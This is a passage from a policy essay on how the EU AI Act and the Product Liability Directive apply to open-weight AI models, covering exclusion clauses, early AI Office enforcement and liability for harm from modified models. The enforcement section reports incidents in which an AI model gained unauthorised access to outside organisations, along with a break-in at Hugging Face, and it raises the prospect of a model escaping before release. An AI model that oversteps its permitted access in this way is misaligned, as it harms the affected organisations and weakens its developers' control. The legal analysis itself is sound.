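A developer can also try to stay outside the Act by keeping its model out of the EU. Under paragraph 59 of the European Commission's model guidelines, it must clearly and unequivocally exclude distribution and use in the EU, including in products other companies mean to sell there. If another company still builds the model into a product for the EU, that company becomes the model's provider.

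Some licences already contain exclusions. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has released Hunyuan models under a licence that doesn't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and forbids use there. This looks like the clear exclusion that the Commission has in mind. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 didn't grant people and companies based in the EU the rights to the models that handle images, but it let them use other companies' products that contained those models. An American business could therefore build such a product and sell it in Paris. Since Meta hadn't excluded this, Meta would probably remain the provider under paragraph 59.

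If the excluded model has systemic risk, a European company that builds on it would take on all the safety duties for a model it did not train, so most companies would choose another model.

Paragraph 59 therefore gives the Commission a way to stop commercial use, since a company in Madrid can't ignore the Commission's fines as easily as one in Singapore. But this works only if the developer has excluded Europe. If the Singapore company ignores the Act instead, it remains the provider, and the businesses that build on its model don't take over its duties. The Commission could remove this anomaly by treating a business as the model's provider whenever the original provider has failed to comply with a final order. That would probably require amending the Act, because its definition of a provider depends on who developed the model and placed it on the market.

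It is also unclear how much a developer must do to make an exclusion genuine. The guidelines don't specify whether a sentence in the licence is enough when anyone in Europe can still download the model. If it is, a developer could avoid the Act's strictest duties with one sentence while its model spread through Europe. Blocking European internet addresses seems a reasonable minimum because it would show that the developer meant the exclusion, even though it wouldn't stop a determined person.

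### Enforcement so far

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. McNeil reported a few days later that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, including OpenAI and DeepSeek. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the New York Times counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit in late September. These groups may overlap, so adding the figures together could count some people twice. Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

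The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have already prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. An open developer can answer the first two questions as fully as a closed one, but it will have little to report about use after release.

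In October, the EU's AI rules faced what Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called their first enforcement test. It concerned OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

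Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could reply that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. This dispute matters less for an open release, because uploading the weights puts the model on the market and ends the exemption. It would still matter if a model escaped or caused damage while its developer was deciding whether to publish it.

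By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it might do so in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It had announced no fine, restriction or recall under these powers, and no public case over the safety of an open model. Some of the companies that received requests may publish open models, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, didn't name them.

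Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk. But four months is a short time for a new regulator. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect, and that none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year.

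The comparison is fair for closed services, which a regulator can still change at the end of a long case, but it is less reassuring for open models. Formal proceedings were expected to start about five months after the break-in at Hugging Face. AISI found that open models lag closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so by the time the Commission's investigation of an ability in a closed model is properly under way, an open model with the same ability may be free to download.

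### What the Product Liability Directive covers

Regulators' fines go to public funds, so they don't compensate people injured through the use of a model. The main new European law on compensation is the Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro before that date, on 4 November, so claims over it come under the 1985 directive. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covers software.

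The new directive settles this by including software in its definition of a product, and its recitals mention AI systems. A manufacturer is liable for damage that a defective product causes, even if it took every care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances. The recitals give the example of an operator who misuses a machine because their concentration lapses.

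Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. Someone wrongly denied a loan by a biased model can't claim, because the directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so a student who posts a model as a hobby is exempt. A company that gives its weights away can still be acting commercially, and one that publishes them to attract customers to its paid service probably is. The courts will have to settle that, and also whether bare weights are software or merely information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. If a business builds free non-commercial software into something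 it sells, the business, not the original author, is liable for defects in that software.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. The original manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. A licence disclaimer, such as the one in the MIT licence, doesn't protect either of them against claims by an injured person.

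### Two people harmed through modified models

Suppose that a large commercial company publishes an open model in spring 2027. That year, a start-up in Spain downloads the model, retrains it so that it no longer declines medical questions, and sells it as an app about medicines. A woman asks the app how much of a painkiller she can safely take. It answers with twice the safe dose, which she takes, and she suffers liver damage.

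She has a good claim against the start-up. People are entitled to expect an app about medicines not to poison them, and she was using it as intended. She has to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the start-up to disclose evidence, and if the start-up refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective.

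If the start-up is bankrupt, she will seek compensation from the model's developer. The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable if the component made the whole product defective. The developer will reply that its model refused to answer such questions until the start-up changed it. Her lawyer can check this by asking the original model the same question. If it refuses to answer, she has a case only against the start-up.

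Under the directive, a manufacturer can't escape liability for a defect that comes from a substantial modification within its control, including one it authorises or consents to. An MIT licence lets everyone modify the model, but a court would more likely require the developer's consent to the particular modification. A claimant's lawyer might argue that the licence authorises every change, but that reading seems too broad because it would make publishers of open models answer for products they have never heard of.

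The second case is much harder. A stranger removes the refusals from the same model and posts the result under a false name. A criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies while treatment is delayed. The patient's family can't find the criminal or the stranger. Even if they found the stranger, somebody who posts models as a hobby may not legally have put anything on the market.

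The family could sue the developer and argue that it should have foreseen that people would remove the model's refusals. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the family must still show that the model was defective. Shutting down a hospital is very different from misusing a product through a lapse of concentration, and a court would probably find the model no more defective than a crowbar used in a burglary.

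The family would have a better chance if the developer had broken its duties under the AI Act. The directive presumes a defect when a product fails to meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If the model had systemic risk and the developer never tested its hacking abilities, the family could argue that Article 55 is such a requirement. Nobody knows yet whether courts will accept this. If they do, a developer that skips the tests will risk compensation claims as well as a fine.

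The timing of the assessment favours open developers. A court considers the product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control, which for published weights is the day of release. A closed model stays under its provider's control, so the provider may be liable for failing to fix a danger it learns about later. The developer of an open model isn't liable merely because users fail to install its corrected version.

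When a manufacturer is outside the EU, like the developer in Singapore, the directive lets victims sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. But it isn't obvious who imports a file that thousands of people have downloaded for themselves. A representative appointed for the AI Act might count as an authorised representative, which would give a reckless developer another reason not to appoint one.

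In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. It could have helped people, such as the rejected loan applicant, whose losses the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Fault-based claims now depend on 27 national laws. Uuk reports that Voss considers AI liability neglected and that other members of the Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to the AI Act.

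### Whether liability deters developers

In principle, liability suits a developer that can't know its users. The developer could estimate how much harm a million downloads will cause without knowing who will cause it. If it had to pay for all of that harm, it would take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. No authority would have to list safeguards or guess anyone's intentions.

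The developer will pay for only a fraction of the harm its model contributes to. Suppose the model contributes to injuries worth €3 million a year, and a precaution that costs €500,000 a year would prevent half of them. The precaution is worthwhile, since it saves victims €1.5 million a year. But if only one victim in ten can trace the injury to the model and win in court, it saves the developer just €150,000 a year in compensation. The developer will pay for the precaution only if at least a third of victims succeed. That share seems optimistic for open models, because the logs are on the user's computer and the weights may have passed through several people's hands.

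Liability deters even less when the harm is very large. If an attack that would do €20 billion of damage has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is €20 million a year. A company with assets of €50 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most €50,000 a year, or one four-hundredth of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does for cars, but insurers would need records of past losses to set a price, and hardly any exist for attacks of this kind.

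Liability can also deter releases that would benefit the public. Suppose an open model brings its users benefits worth €400 million and causes €10 million of harm, while its developer earns €5 million from a hosted version. The benefits far exceed the harm, but the developer would lose €5 million if it had to pay for all the harm, because it gives most of the benefits away. A closed provider can charge for more of the benefits, so it can better afford to pay for the harm.

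Compensation law therefore deters the seller of a finished product, such as the medicines app, more than it deters a developer whose weights help a stranger attack a hospital, because people harmed by the app know whom to sue.
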